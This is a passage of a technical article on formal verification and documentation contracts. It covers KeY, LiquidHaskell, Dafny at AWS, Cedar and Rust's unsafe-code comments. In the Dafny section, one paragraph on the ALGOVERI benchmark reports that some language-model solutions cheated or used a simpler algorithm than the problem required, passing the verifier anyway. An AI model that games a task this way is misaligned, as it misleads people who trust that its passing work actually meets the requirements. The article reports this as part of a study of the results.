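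The two remaining methods had so many possible paths that KeY ran out of memory, and the team had to extend the tool to finish the proofs. The methods are near mirror images, but different people proved them, and one proof took about 2.5 person-days while the other took about 30. Once the specifications were settled and KeY was improved, redoing the original three months of proofs took about a week.

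| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 505 |
| Lines of specification | 508 |
| Proof steps | 2,966,522 |
| Steps applied by hand | 28,791 |

Most of the manual steps were routine, such as hiding irrelevant formulas from the automatic search. The team estimated that 5–10% of them, still more than a thousand, needed some ingenuity. The specification of mergeCollapse alone runs to 48 lines, for 13 lines of code. The team was also unusually well qualified. CWI, the Dutch institute where the work took place, credits KeY itself to two of the team, Richard Bubel and Reiner Hähnle. Few teams could spare the months, though an ordinary team could probably spare the afternoon.

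A second study suggests that TimSort's false comment was not an isolated case. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues used KeY on the other main sorting routine in Java's standard library, which handles arrays of plain numbers. They proved that the code sorts correctly, but found that a loop invariant written in its comments was false. Because the code was correct, no crash or wrong result would have exposed the error in the comment.

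## LiquidHaskell: putting documented conditions into types

De Gouw and colleagues spent months on TimSort partly because KeY could not prove all of their conditions without help. Refinement types limit what a condition can express, which makes the proofs mostly automatic. A programmer adds a short logical condition to an ordinary type, and an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers and similar data, checks whether the program satisfies it. LiquidHaskell adds refinement types to Haskell, whose programmers already rely heavily on types to catch mistakes.

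### A warning about an index

Haskell's bytestring library stores text and other data as blocks of bytes. Its function unsafeIndex returns the byte at a given position without checking that the position exists, which saves time. According to the comment above it, the function "omits the bounds check", so callers must make sure the position exists.

Haskell's ordinary types don't stop a program from reading outside a string, because valid and invalid positions are both integers. In a demonstration by LiquidHaskell's developers, position 2 of the string "dog" gives 103, the code for g. Position 10 gives 0, which comes from memory outside the string, and position 10,000,000,000 crashes the program. In Vazou's talk *LiquidHaskell*, requesting too many characters from the four-letter text "Niki" returns six extra. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 leaked private data from web servers in much the same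 way.

LiquidHaskell's *Evaluation*, a set of slides, prints the warning next to a refinement type that replaces it:

```
unsafeIndex :: b:ByteString
            -> {v:Nat | v < bLength b}
            -> Word8
```

The arrows separate the arguments from each other and from the result. The first argument is a string b, the second is a natural number v smaller than the length of b, and the result is a byte. A programmer who passes 10 with the string "dog" now gets an error before the program runs.

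### From a call to an implication

In general, a refinement type has the form {v:B | p}, where B is an ordinary type and p is a condition on its values. Here are types for find and for a function get that reads one element of an array, in slightly simplified notation:

```
type Pos A = {v:Int | 0 <= v && v < len A}

get  :: a:Array -> Pos a -> Int
find :: a:Array -> key:Int -> {v:Int | -1 <= v && v < len a}
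```

Pos a is the type of valid positions in the array a. The result type of find covers part of its docstring's first sentence: the answer is either a valid position or −1. Suppose a caller looks up a price and immediately reads the array at the result:

```
r = find prices 500
get prices r
```

The function get needs a value of type Pos prices, but r has the type that find returns. The call is safe if every value of the second type also belongs to the first, or in other words if the second is a subtype of the first. That is the case if this implication holds for all v:

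(−1 ≤ v ∧ v < len prices) ⇒ (0 ≤ v ∧ v < len prices)

The SMT solver looks for values that make the left side true and the right side false. It finds v = −1, which works for an array of any length, so LiquidHaskell rejects the call. The calling code doesn't handle the case where 500 is absent.

The caller can correct this by testing r first:

```
if r >= 0 then get prices r else 0
```

In the `then` branch, LiquidHaskell adds the test to what it may assume about r:

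(r ≥ 0 ∧ v = r ∧ −1 ≤ v ∧ v < len prices) ⇒ (0 ≤ v ∧ v < len prices)

A counterexample would need v to be negative or at least len prices. If v is negative, so is r, which contradicts r ≥ 0. If v is at least len prices, that contradicts v < len prices. The solver therefore finds no counterexample, and LiquidHaskell accepts the call.

### Which conditions the solver can decide

If p could be any Haskell expression, no algorithm could decide every such implication. Liquid types, the kind of refinement type that LiquidHaskell uses, therefore restrict p to decidable logics, in which an algorithm can always determine whether an implication holds. Roughly, conditions may use comparisons, addition, multiplication by constants, and functions about which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs.

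Multiplying two variables goes beyond this. *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) points out that real tools let programmers write such conditions anyway, because the solver can sometimes simplify them. If b is 2, for example, a × b > 0 becomes a + a > 0. But programmers can't easily predict which conditions will work.

Conditions about "every element" also fall outside the basic logic, but the types of the elements can often express them. Haskell's Data.Map library stores keys in a search tree, and a comment above its function join requires every key in the left tree to be smaller than a given key k. The corresponding type for the left tree is:

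```
Map {v:a | v < k} b
```

This is a map whose keys all have the type "smaller than k". The condition mentions only one key, so the solver can handle it. Estler and colleagues found almost no conditions of this kind in the contracts they counted, so an easy way to write them is useful.

Conditions also need to refer to the shape of a data structure. LiquidHaskell provides measures for this, which are simple functions that programmers can use inside conditions. The length of a list is one:

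```
len []     = 0
len (x:xs) = 1 + len xs
```

Here [] is the empty list, and x:xs is a list with first element x and remaining elements xs. LiquidHaskell attaches each line to the type of the operation that builds that kind of list, so the solver never has to work through the recursion. Haskell's head function returns the first element of a list and crashes if the list is empty. The measure lets us give its argument the type {v:[a] | len v > 0}. The call head [] then requires len v = 0 to imply len v > 0, which is false. For head (x:xs), the length is 1 + len xs, which is always positive.

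### How LiquidHaskell infers conditions

Writing a refinement for every variable would take too long, so LiquidHaskell infers most of them. It starts from a finite list of templates, such as 0 ≤ v, v ≤ len a and v < len a, and assumes they all hold. It then removes any that the program violates, and repeats this until there are none left to remove.

A Haskell programmer would write the loop of a binary search, for example, as a recursive function `go lo hi`. The first call is `go 0 (len a)`. The template `v < len a` is false for `hi`, which equals `len a`, and may be false for `lo` because the array may be empty, so LiquidHaskell removes it for both. The later calls, `go (mid + 1) hi` and `go lo mid`, satisfy the two remaining templates, so `lo` and `hi` always lie between 0 and `len a`. The code reads `a[mid]` only when `lo < hi`, so `mid` is at least `lo` and less than `hi`, which makes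 it a valid position.

This loop invariant, which nobody had to write, proves that find never reads outside the array. It does not prove that find gives the right answer, because the proof of that in the first section also used the fact that everything before lo is smaller than key, which no template in the list expresses.

### Eleven thousand lines of library code

In *LiquidHaskell*, Vazou, Seidel and Jhala (2014) applied the tool to popular Haskell libraries they had not written. The table combines figures from the LiquidHaskell slides with the properties listed in a draft of Vazou's master's thesis, which covers the same experiments.

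| Code | Lines | Specifications | Seconds | Main properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xmonad (one module) | 256 | 74 | 27 | No duplicates in its main data structure |
| Data.List | 814 | 46 | 26 | Sizes of lists |
| Data.Set.Splay | 149 | 27 | 27 | Functions finish; trees stay ordered |
| vector-algorithms | 1,219 | 76 | 89 | Array accesses stay in bounds |
| HsColour | 1,047 | 19 | 196 | Functions handle every case |
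| Data.Map | 1,396 | 125 | 174 | Functions finish; trees stay ordered |
| text | 3,128 | 305 | 499 | Memory safety, some correctness |
| bytestring | 3,505 | 307 | 294 | Memory safety, termination, some correctness |
| Total | 11,512 | 977 | 1,336 | |

According to the thesis draft, the specifications total 1,975 lines, or about two lines each. There is roughly one line of specification for every six lines of code, whereas TimSort needed about one for every line. Hints to help the solver added another 3.5%. The full check took 22 minutes, which is slow for a type checker, but a programmer can recheck only the functions that have changed.

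Vazou describes the specifications as machine-checkable versions of the comments around each function. Programmers write them between special comment markers, so the ordinary Haskell compiler ignores them. If a team stops running LiquidHaskell, its refinement types can go out of date just as English comments do.

The study found one bug in more than 11,000 lines, a subtle mistake in how the text library handled Unicode characters. *LiquidHaskell*'s developers fixed it and also report it in *From Safety To Termination And Back* (2014). One bug is few for that much code, though these were mature libraries with many users. The developers also chose the libraries themselves and sometimes had to alter the code slightly before the tool would accept it, so an ordinary team might have had a harder time.

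Vazou later tried the tool on code from the company Awake Networks. Slides hosted by UC San Diego report that annotations made up 2.34% of the roughly 21,000 lines. They describe verification as generally easy, apart from some rewriting and a few unsupported Haskell features.

### Why functions have to finish

Many of the specifications concern termination, which in Haskell affects whether the other checks can be trusted. Under partial correctness, a function that never returns satisfies any condition on its result, even an impossible one. This is harmless in most languages because the code after the call never runs. But Haskell computes a value only when the program needs it, so later code that doesn't use the result can still run. The checker would have assumed the impossible condition when checking that code, and because an impossible assumption implies anything, it could accept an unsafe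 call there.

Vazou, Seidel and colleagues showed in *Refinement Types For Haskell* that the standard method is unsound for Haskell for this reason. They designed a type system that tracks which computations may never finish, and LiquidHaskell tries to prove that the rest finish. Slides by LiquidHaskell's developers cover 503 recursive functions (functions that call themselves). The tool proved without help that 67% of them finish. It failed on 20, and 12 of those do run forever, such as a program's main input loop.

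### What the types leave out

A function that always returns −1 satisfies the refinement type given above for find, because the type rules out invalid positions but doesn't relate the result to key.

Several specifications in the library study are weak in the same way. The study showed that the sorting routines in the vector-algorithms library access arrays safely, but not that they sort. The bytestring function group splits a string into runs of identical letters, so that "aart" becomes "aa", "r" and "t". Its refinement type, as given in Vazou's draft, requires the pieces to be non-empty and their lengths to add up to the length of the input. A version that returned "aart" in one piece would also satisfy this type.

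LiquidHaskell also treats Int, Haskell's ordinary integer type, as having no size limit, as *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) notes. Gamboa and colleagues use this function to introduce refinement types:

```
abs :: Int -> Nat
abs n = if n > 0 then n else (-n)
```

For the else branch, the solver has to show that if n is not positive, then −n is at least 0. This is true of mathematical integers, so LiquidHaskell accepts the function. But a 64-bit Int has one more negative value than positive values. Negating the lowest value returns the same number, so abs returns a result that is not a Nat. LiquidHaskell would miss the overflow in the sixth sentence of find's docstring for the same reason. Vazou lists fixed-width integers among the tool's limitations and was unsure how much an exact treatment would slow it down. The tool also assumes without checking that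 the types programmers give to C functions are correct.

The first of these gaps, the missing account of what a function computes, is the one that later work has done most to close. Vazou (2016), in *Liquid Haskell*, her doctoral thesis, presents refinement reflection, which copies the code of a function into the type of its result. Suppose a programmer writes a slow but obvious search:

```
member key []     = False
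member key (x:xs) = x == key || member key xs
```

Without reflection, when a condition mentions member, the solver can use only the fact that equal inputs give equal outputs. Reflection adds one step of the definition for each call that appears in a proof. To prove that 7 is a member of [5, 7], the programmer mentions member 7 [5, 7], which unfolds to "5 = 7 or member 7 [7]", and then member 7 [7], which unfolds to "7 = 7 or member 7 []". The solver can finish the proof from there. A programmer could use the same method to prove that find returns −1 exactly when member returns False, which is much closer to what the docstring means.

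The proofs are Haskell functions, and a proof about lists of any length calls itself on a shorter list. *Theorem proving for all* (Vazou, Breitner and colleagues, 2018) aims to let people learning Haskell check proofs that they would otherwise write on paper. However, a person has to supply steps that the solver handles for basic refinement types.

### Nineteen programmers try it

Liquid types date from 2008 and have versions for C, Java, JavaScript, Rust and Haskell. Fonseca writes in *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, a blog post about his study with Gamboa, that none has become mainstream, even among Haskell programmers. They did the study to find out why.

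The study had 19 participants. Twelve knew Haskell but had not used LiquidHaskell: seven developers, four undergraduates and a faculty member. In sessions of up to two hours, they worked through a shortened version of the official tutorial and then built a queue, thinking aloud. The other seven were experienced users, six of whom had stopped using the tool. The researchers interviewed them and asked them to show a project of their own.

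Gamboa and colleagues identified nine barriers. They saw five in both groups:

- an unclear divide between Haskell and LiquidHaskell
- confusing verification features, such as measures
- unfamiliarity with proof
- unhelpful error messages
- limited support in code editors

Only the experienced users reported the other four:

- the limits of automation
- slow or unpredictable solving
- a shortage of learning materials
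- difficult installation

Six of the new users wrote round brackets in a type where LiquidHaskell requires curly ones. The resulting error message reported an unexpected minus sign and included "bareTyArgP", a name from the tool's internals. All seven experienced users also had trouble with error messages. One described getting a message like "5 is not less than 4" and not knowing what it meant for the program. Vazou's thesis draft had listed obscure messages as a limitation about a decade earlier. The problem comes partly from the method itself, because the solver works on formulas that may look very different from the programmer's code.

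Participants also had difficulty with the specifications themselves. One participant, asked to specify a function that removes one item from a queue, required only that the new queue be shorter than the old one. It should be shorter by exactly one, but LiquidHaskell accepts the weaker condition without warning. Another participant observed that a failed check certainly meant there was a problem, but that the specification might still be too permissive when the check passed. In pilot sessions, the researchers asked people to work out a complex invariant themselves, but dropped the exercise because it took more than 30 minutes.

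One experienced user added a measure and found that every property in the program then passed. The measure contradicted another function, so the solver could prove anything from the contradiction. Someone who looked only at whether the check passed would have missed the error.

The study was small, and the researchers say their counts don't measure how common each problem is. The new users worked with an older version of the tool, because the latest one would have broken the tutorial, and an interviewer was there to help them. But they already knew Haskell and had volunteered to try the tool, so a typical team would probably find it even harder.

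LiquidHaskell is still under development. Its package page (Jhala, Vazou and Seidel, *liquidhaskell*) lists a release for version 9.14.1 of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, though each release supports only one GHC version. *Lava* (2026) translates LiquidHaskell into Rocq, a proof assistant, to give it firmer foundations.

Refinement types may have better prospects in more widely used languages. Gamboa and colleagues describe an earlier study of LiquidJava, which adds refinement types to Java. All 30 participants were interested in adopting it, but they found complex specifications hard to understand without documentation.

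## Dafny and the AWS authorization engine

Dafny's contracts look much like Eiffel's, except that a verifier tries to prove them before the program runs. Unlike the refinement type for find, a Dafny contract can relate the result to key, because its conditions may refer to every element of an array. With such conditions, the SMT solver can no longer decide every formula it receives, so Dafny sometimes fails to verify a correct program.

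### The contract and the loop

```
method Find(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures -1 <= r < a.Length
  ensures r >= 0 ==> a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < key
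    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> key < a[i]
    decreases hi - lo
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key      { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > key { hi := mid; }
    else                 { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The `requires` line specifies that the array is sorted. The `ensures` lines replace the first sentence of the docstring. They specify that the result lies between −1 and the last position, that a non-negative result is a position where `key` occurs, and that a negative result means `key` is not in the array.

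The contract in the first section needed an extra clause to stop `find` from changing the array. In Dafny, a method may change an existing array only if its contract has a `modifies` clause that covers the array. `Find` has no such clause, so Dafny rejects a version that overwrites `a[0]` with `key`.

The invariants about elements come from the hand proof in the first section. The invariant about `lo` and `hi` keeps both markers within range, so `a[mid]` always exists. The `decreases` line gives the termination measure, `hi - lo`, which the first section used to show that the loop stops. Dafny would guess this measure if the line were missing. For the faulty version with `lo := mid`, Dafny would report that `hi - lo` might not decrease.

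### From the loop to the solver

Dafny first translates the method into Boogie, a simpler language for building verifiers. Boogie then produces formulas for an SMT solver called Z3. Consider the branch where `a[mid]` is smaller than `key` and `lo` moves to `mid + 1`. Dafny has to show that everything before the new `lo` is still smaller than `key`. In simplified notation, with n for the length of the array, the Boogie code for this branch is:

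```
assume forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < n ==> a[i] <= a[j];
havoc lo, hi;
assume 0 <= lo < hi <= n;
assume forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < key;
mid := (lo + hi) div 2;
assume a[mid] < key;
lo := mid + 1;
assert forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < key;
```

`havoc` gives lo and hi arbitrary values, so one pass through this code stands for every pass of the loop. The `assume` lines supply facts, and the `assert` line is the claim to prove. Boogie replaces lo in the claim with mid + 1. Without the facts that this step doesn't need, the proof obligation is:

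(array sorted ∧ 0 ≤ mid < n ∧ a[mid] < key) ⇒ a[i] < key for every i from 0 to mid

Z3 looks for a counterexample, which would be a position k ≤ mid with a[k] ≥ key. None exists, because a[mid] < key and the array is sorted, so a[k] ≤ a[mid] for every earlier k. The invariant therefore still holds after this branch.

The hard step to automate is choosing k and mid, out of all possible pairs of positions, for the sortedness condition. Z3 relies on triggers, which are patterns that determine when it tries a general statement on particular values. With the trigger a[i], a[j], it tries pairs of positions whose elements already appear in the formula. Here those positions are k and mid, so it soon finds the right pair. When no term in the formula matches a trigger, Z3 may never try the instance the proof needs, and the proof then fails even though the formula is true.

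### Hints, ghost code and lemmas

An article on the Dafny project's website gives an example of a correct program that fails to verify. A method computes the integer square root of N by starting r at 0 and adding 1 while (r+1)² ≤ N. Its postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r+1)². After the loop, the verifier can use only the loop's invariants and the fact that the loop condition is now false. The false condition implies N < (r+1)², but without an invariant the verifier cannot prove r² ≤ N. The programmer has to add r² ≤ N as an invariant, although it does not change how the program runs.

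Dafny reports much the same failure whether the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or a hint is missing, so the programmer has to work out which. The article also describes a test in which researchers removed all the hints from 326 programs collected from GitHub. Dafny still verified 243 of them and failed to verify the other 83.

Invariants are one kind of ghost code, which the verifier reads and the compiler erases. Other kinds include extra variables, assertions and lemmas. A lemma in Dafny is a method that exists only to prove something. Its precondition is the hypothesis, its postcondition is the conclusion, and its body is the proof.

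`Find` would need a lemma if its precondition said only that each element is no greater than the next. This means the same thing to a person, but to show that a[k] ≤ a[mid], the solver would have to chain together an unknown number of steps. That takes induction, which Z3 does not do by itself. The following lemma supplies it:

```
lemma Ascending(a: array<int>, i: int, j: int)
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length - 1 ==> a[k] <= a[k+1]
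  requires 0 <= i <= j < a.Length
  ensures a[i] <= a[j]
  decreases j - i
{
  if i < j { Ascending(a, i, j - 1); }
}
```

The lemma calls itself to show that a[i] ≤ a[j−1], and a[j−1] ≤ a[j] follows from the precondition. `Find` could then call `Ascending` for the positions before mid.

### What happens to the overflow sentence

Dafny's type `int` has no largest value, so `lo + hi` cannot overflow. The standard compiler to Java preserves this behaviour by using `BigInteger`, a Java class for integers of any size, which is slower than ordinary machine arithmetic. The proof of `Find` is correct, but the last sentence of the docstring, about an older version that overflowed, no longer applies to anything in the program.

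A programmer who wants machine integers can define a bounded type:

```
newtype int32 = x: int | -0x80000000 <= x < 0x80000000
```

For values of this type, Dafny must prove that every sum stays within the limits. If lo and hi have type `int32`, `(lo + hi) / 2` fails verification, because lo could be 1,500,000,000 and hi one more. The usual replacement, `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, passes because no intermediate result exceeds hi. The contract also needs a precondition that the array's length fits in the type. Dafny now enforces the technical half of the docstring's last sentence. The historical half remains a comment, which is still useful to anyone wondering why the code doesn't use the simpler formula.

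*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) provides some evidence of how much Dafny's abstractions help. It presents matching contracts for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean (where the programmer writes proofs in much more detail). Language models had to write the code and proofs, with several rounds of error messages to help them correct mistakes. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of the problems in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, which had fewer rounds, solved 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in each of the other two.

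More recent models would probably do better, and Verus is also at a disadvantage because there is little Verus code to train on. But nearly every model did best in Dafny, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its mathematical integers and automatic memory management. In their example of a search in a sorted list, the Verus version stores positions as machine integers, and its proof has to convert them to mathematical integers before reasoning about them. So Dafny is easier partly because, by default, its proofs don't have to address the problem that the old version of find had.

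The contract above leaves out the docstring's sentence about logarithmic time, so a version of `Find` that reads the array from left to right satisfies the entire contract. In the same study, Dafny accepted 55.8% of Gemini's solutions, but the figure fell to 40.3% after a second model removed those that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the problem asked for.

### Turning an old engine into a specification

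Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has an authorization engine that decides whether to allow requests to its services. The engine handles over a billion requests a second for more than 200 services. It applies policies that customers write. For example, a policy might allow a user to read image files in her own folder.

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how AWS replaced this engine, a Java program, with a verified one. After the engine had been in use for about a decade, AWS found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not disrupt existing customers. The team considered verifying the Java directly with a tool such as KeY, which de Gouw and colleagues had used on TimSort, but such tools struggled with the engine's exceptions and mutable data. Instead, the team wrote a new engine in Dafny, which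 researchers had already used for large systems such as IronFleet, and translated it into Java.

Verified compilers and cryptographic libraries usually implement a published standard. The engine had none, so the team worked out its rules from the old Java code and from internal and public documentation. The top level of the resulting specification is short. With the types of the arguments left out, it is:

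```
function Evaluate(policies, request): Answer {
  if MatchesDeny(policies, request) then ExplicitDeny
  else if MatchesAllow(policies, request) then Allow
  else ImplicitDeny
}
```

The specification is a program, though a slow one, so the team could run it against the old engine. In early 2020 Dafny could not yet produce the Java they needed for this, so they wrote a temporary version in Scala. Random requests made poor tests because almost none match a policy, and the engine denies those that don't. The team therefore wrote generators that produce matching policies and requests. After about three person-months, this testing had found 13 differences between the specification and the old engine, which the team corrected.

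They also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, some of which restate the documentation. One sentence of the public documentation reads: "An explicit deny in any policy overrides any allows." The corresponding lemma, again simplified, is:

```
lemma DenyTrumpsAllow(policies, request, p, s)
  requires p in policies && s in p.statements
  requires Matches(s, request) && s.effect == Deny
  ensures Evaluate(policies, request) == ExplicitDeny
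```

Copying a specification from existing code normally risks copying its bugs, but the team wanted to keep the old engine's behaviour because customers' policies depended on it. The lemmas gave them a second check, since a failed proof could have revealed where that behaviour did not match the engine's documentation.

### Four years of work

The new engine has one fast method for each function in the specification, with a postcondition that both return the same result. The function that matches names against patterns such as `photo-*.jpg` is about ten lines long in the specification but can take exponential time. The fast version is 220 lines long, and half of those lines are ghost code.

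| Part of the new engine | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's libraries | 1,557 |
| Dafny implementation | 2,751 |
| Generated Java | 3,303 |

The AWS authorization engine has more than four lines of specification and proof for every line of implementation, whereas the LiquidHaskell study needed one line of specification for every six lines of code. However, the LiquidHaskell specifications mostly covered narrower properties, such as array accesses staying in bounds.

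The project took four years. Chakarov and colleagues say the effort was split evenly between the specification, implementation and proofs; the compiler; and testing. They don't give the team's size, but the paper has 38 authors, including Dafny's creator, Rustan Leino, and most companies could not assemble such a group.

### Proofs that break after small edits

Some of that time went on repairing proofs that had previously worked. An SMT solver chooses which facts to try first, and a renamed variable, an extra definition or a new version of the solver can change those choices. The solver may then run out of time before it finds a proof, even if the formula is still true. Chakarov and colleagues report that most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days.

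The team first moved verification to a standard setup in the cloud, which removed differences between machines and cut the time for a full check from 30 minutes to less than 10. They then ran each proof with several random seeds and measured how much the solver's effort varied. A large variation suggested that the proof was fragile, and at the peak, 41 proof obligations were fragile. Reviewers received these measurements with each proposed change and could block changes that made the proofs much less stable.

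Finally, they rewrote the worst proofs so that the solver had less to search for. Dafny lets a programmer hide a function's definition from the solver by making the function opaque, then reveal it only where a proof needs it. After this work, only four obligations remained fragile. Much of the stability came from people writing out steps they had previously left to the solver, and the proofs in the string-handling module grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

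### Java that people could read

AWS would not deploy the new engine unless people who knew authorization but not Dafny could review it. The abstract of *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, a talk on the project, describes a code base where many developers are unfamiliar with formal methods. Dafny's standard compiler gave variables names such as `_0_i` and wrapped simple comparisons in calls to BigInteger.

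The team therefore wrote their own compiler for DafnyLite, a part of Dafny that corresponds closely to ordinary Java. Programmers use Dafny descriptions of Java's lists and strings, so the generated Java can use the real ones. Positions in a string have the bounded type nat31, which becomes a plain Java `int`. The compiler translates almost line by line, then tidies the result in 30 small steps. The proofs cover the Dafny code but not the compiler, so the team tested the compiler on random programs and had people review the generated Java. The tests exposed several bugs in the compiler.

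### A thousand trillion comparisons

Throughout 2023, AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, without letting it decide any of them. AWS began with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased the share to 100%. The comparison revealed seven mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools.

In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to simplify the proofs, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. The old engine used milliseconds, and this occasionally changed the authorization decision. The proofs could not have caught this difference, because the new code matched its specification exactly. Other mismatches involved unusual wildcard patterns and Unicode text.

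The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, and AWS put it into service in early 2024. AWS then ran the old engine in the background for another month and found no differences. Average response time across all services fell by 65%. The proofs also helped with speed, because the team could optimize the code and then prove that it still met the specification. None of these optimizations produced a wrong decision in testing.

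Customers still read the public documentation, which the engine has to follow. Engineers planning a change can read the Dafny specification, which is much simpler than the fast code, and reviewers and operators can read the generated Java. The specification took over one job that documentation does badly, giving developers an exact account of what the engine should do.

### Cedar leaves Dafny for Lean

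Cedar is a newer, open-source policy language from AWS. Its developers write the production code by hand in Rust. They also write a simple model of it in a verification language, prove properties of the model, and run millions of random inputs through both to check that they agree. This gives less assurance than the authorization engine's method, because only testing links the proofs to the production code.

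The first model of Cedar was written in Dafny. *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* (Cedar, 2023) explains why the developers decided to switch. Dafny's automation worked well for basic properties, such as a denial overriding a permission, and none of those proofs exceeded about 200 lines. It worked less well for Cedar's validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them. The main theorem is that a policy the validator accepts can never cause a type error, such as comparing a user with a number. Its proof took about 2,000 lines, and the developers concluded that such proofs had to be highly detailed to remain fast and easy to maintain. Lean suited that style better, and they wanted to switch while the project was still small.

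They accepted the proposal within two weeks, in October 2023, and retired the Dafny model in a March 2024 release. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Lean proofs for the validator take 4,686 lines, though these may cover more than the Dafny proof did. Lean checks all of Cedar's proofs and compiles the models in about three minutes. As with the string module in the authorization engine, people wrote more of the proof themselves and left less to an unpredictable search.

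Work on the model and proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, including one that random testing had missed and that made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Testing found another 21 bugs in various parts of Cedar. One concerned an early feature that returned the size of a string. The model and the Rust code gave different answers because "size" could mean the number of bytes, of Unicode code points, or of characters as a reader sees them. The developers eventually removed the feature because they decided it would confuse users more than it helped them.

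### Dafny at AWS now

The authorization engine's developers still make their changes in Dafny, and the Dafny website lists teams at Amazon among its users. The language is also still being developed. The August 2025 notes for Dafny 4.11.0 include a change that makes some proofs more stable by choosing triggers automatically. The programme in POPL's *Dafny 2026* (2026) lists an AWS researcher as one of two people closing the Dafny workshop in January 2026.

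However, AWS's recent announcements are about Lean. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that Amazon has made the largest donation the non-profit that develops Lean has ever received. AWS is also using Lean to build Strata, a framework for describing programming languages precisely enough to verify code written in them, including code that AI agents write. AWS seems to be keeping Dafny for systems that already depend on it while doing more of its new verification work in Lean.

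## Rust's safety comments and the effort to make them contracts

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors before a program runs. The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and which parts have borrowed it, and rejects ordinary code in which one thread could write to data that another is reading. If `find` borrows its array in the usual way, the compiler enforces the fourth sentence of its docstring, so the docstring doesn't need that sentence.

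These rules also forbid some correct programs, so Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`. Such code can do a few extra things, such as reading through a raw pointer, a memory address that may not point to valid data. A mistake can then cause undefined behaviour, meaning the language places no limits on what the program does next. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) counts about 7,500 unsafe functions in that library and another 3,000 safe functions that use unsafe code internally.

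### A contract and its proof in prose

Calling an unsafe function is only safe under conditions that the compiler can't check. By convention, its documentation lists them under the heading "# Safety". The programmer who calls it then adds a comment beginning with "SAFETY" to argue that they hold. For example, the unsafe function `get_unchecked` reads an array element without first checking that the position exists. A fast version of `find` could use it inside the loop:

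```
// SAFETY: lo <= mid < hi <= a.len()
let x = unsafe { *a.get_unchecked(mid) };
```

The heading states a precondition, and the comment is a short proof that the caller meets it. The Rust Project's *Keyword unsafe* describes this arrangement as a contract with proof obligations. In this case, the proof is part of the loop invariant from the first section.

"The array must be sorted" would not go under a "# Safety" heading. An unsorted array makes `find` return wrong answers, but `mid` stays in range, so there is no undefined behaviour.

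Clippy, Rust's standard code-checking tool, warns if a public unsafe function has no "# Safety" section, according to Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.MISSING_SAFETY_DOC*, but it can't tell whether the section is true or complete. The Rust Project's *Improving Unsafe Code Documentation in the Rust Standard Library* gives an example of an incomplete one. A function `foo` requires a pointer to be readable and properly aligned, meaning that its address is a multiple of a number set by the data's type. Another unsafe function, `bar`, calls `foo` with a SAFETY comment that explains only why the pointer is readable. `bar` doesn't ensure alignment itself, so its "# Safety" section should require callers to do so, but it doesn't.

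### A condition that fits on one line

`NonNull` is a type of pointer that is never null, which means that it never holds the address zero. Its function `new_unchecked` turns a raw pointer into a `NonNull` without testing it. The whole "# Safety" section reads "`ptr` must be non-null", and the corresponding precondition is:

```
requires(!ptr.is_null())
```

The library's source file, the Rust Project's *non_null.rs*, already contains this test as an optional runtime check. A neighbouring function, `new`, tests the pointer with an `if` statement and calls `new_unchecked` only if the test succeeds. A verifier can prove this call safe in the same way that LiquidHaskell accepted `get` after the test `r >= 0`.

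### Conditions that don't

The function `from_raw_parts` takes a pointer and a length and returns a slice, a view of that many elements in memory. The Rust Project's *Function from_raw_parts* lists what the caller must guarantee. The table compares the main conditions with the runtime check in the Rust Project's source file, *raw.rs*.

| Condition | Does the runtime check cover it? |
|---|---|
| The pointer is aligned and not null | Yes |
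| The total size is within the allowed limit | Yes |
| The memory belongs to a single allocation | No |
| Every element has been initialized | No |
| Nothing changes the memory while the slice is in use, with one listed exception | No |

An allocation is a block of memory that the program obtained in one piece. The documentation warns about a function that joins two slices after asserting that one ends exactly where the other begins. Even if the assertion passes, the call can be undefined behaviour, because matching addresses don't show that the slices belong to the same allocation. Two separate variables may happen to sit next to each other in memory.

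Ordinary Rust also has no expression that tests whether memory has been initialized. The last condition is even harder, because it concerns what happens after the function returns, while a precondition describes the moment of the call.

Le Blanc and Lam (2025) describe a further difficulty in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort*. A postcondition on `from_raw_parts` that the slice is aligned would be evaluated too late, because merely creating a misaligned slice is undefined behaviour in Rust. The programmer can make alignment a precondition instead. In a longer function, though, the dangerous value may depend on intermediate results, and the condition then has to go in the middle of the code.

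`Rc::from_raw` must be given a pointer that came from `Rc::into_raw`. To check this, a tool has to track where each pointer came from.

### A contest to verify the library

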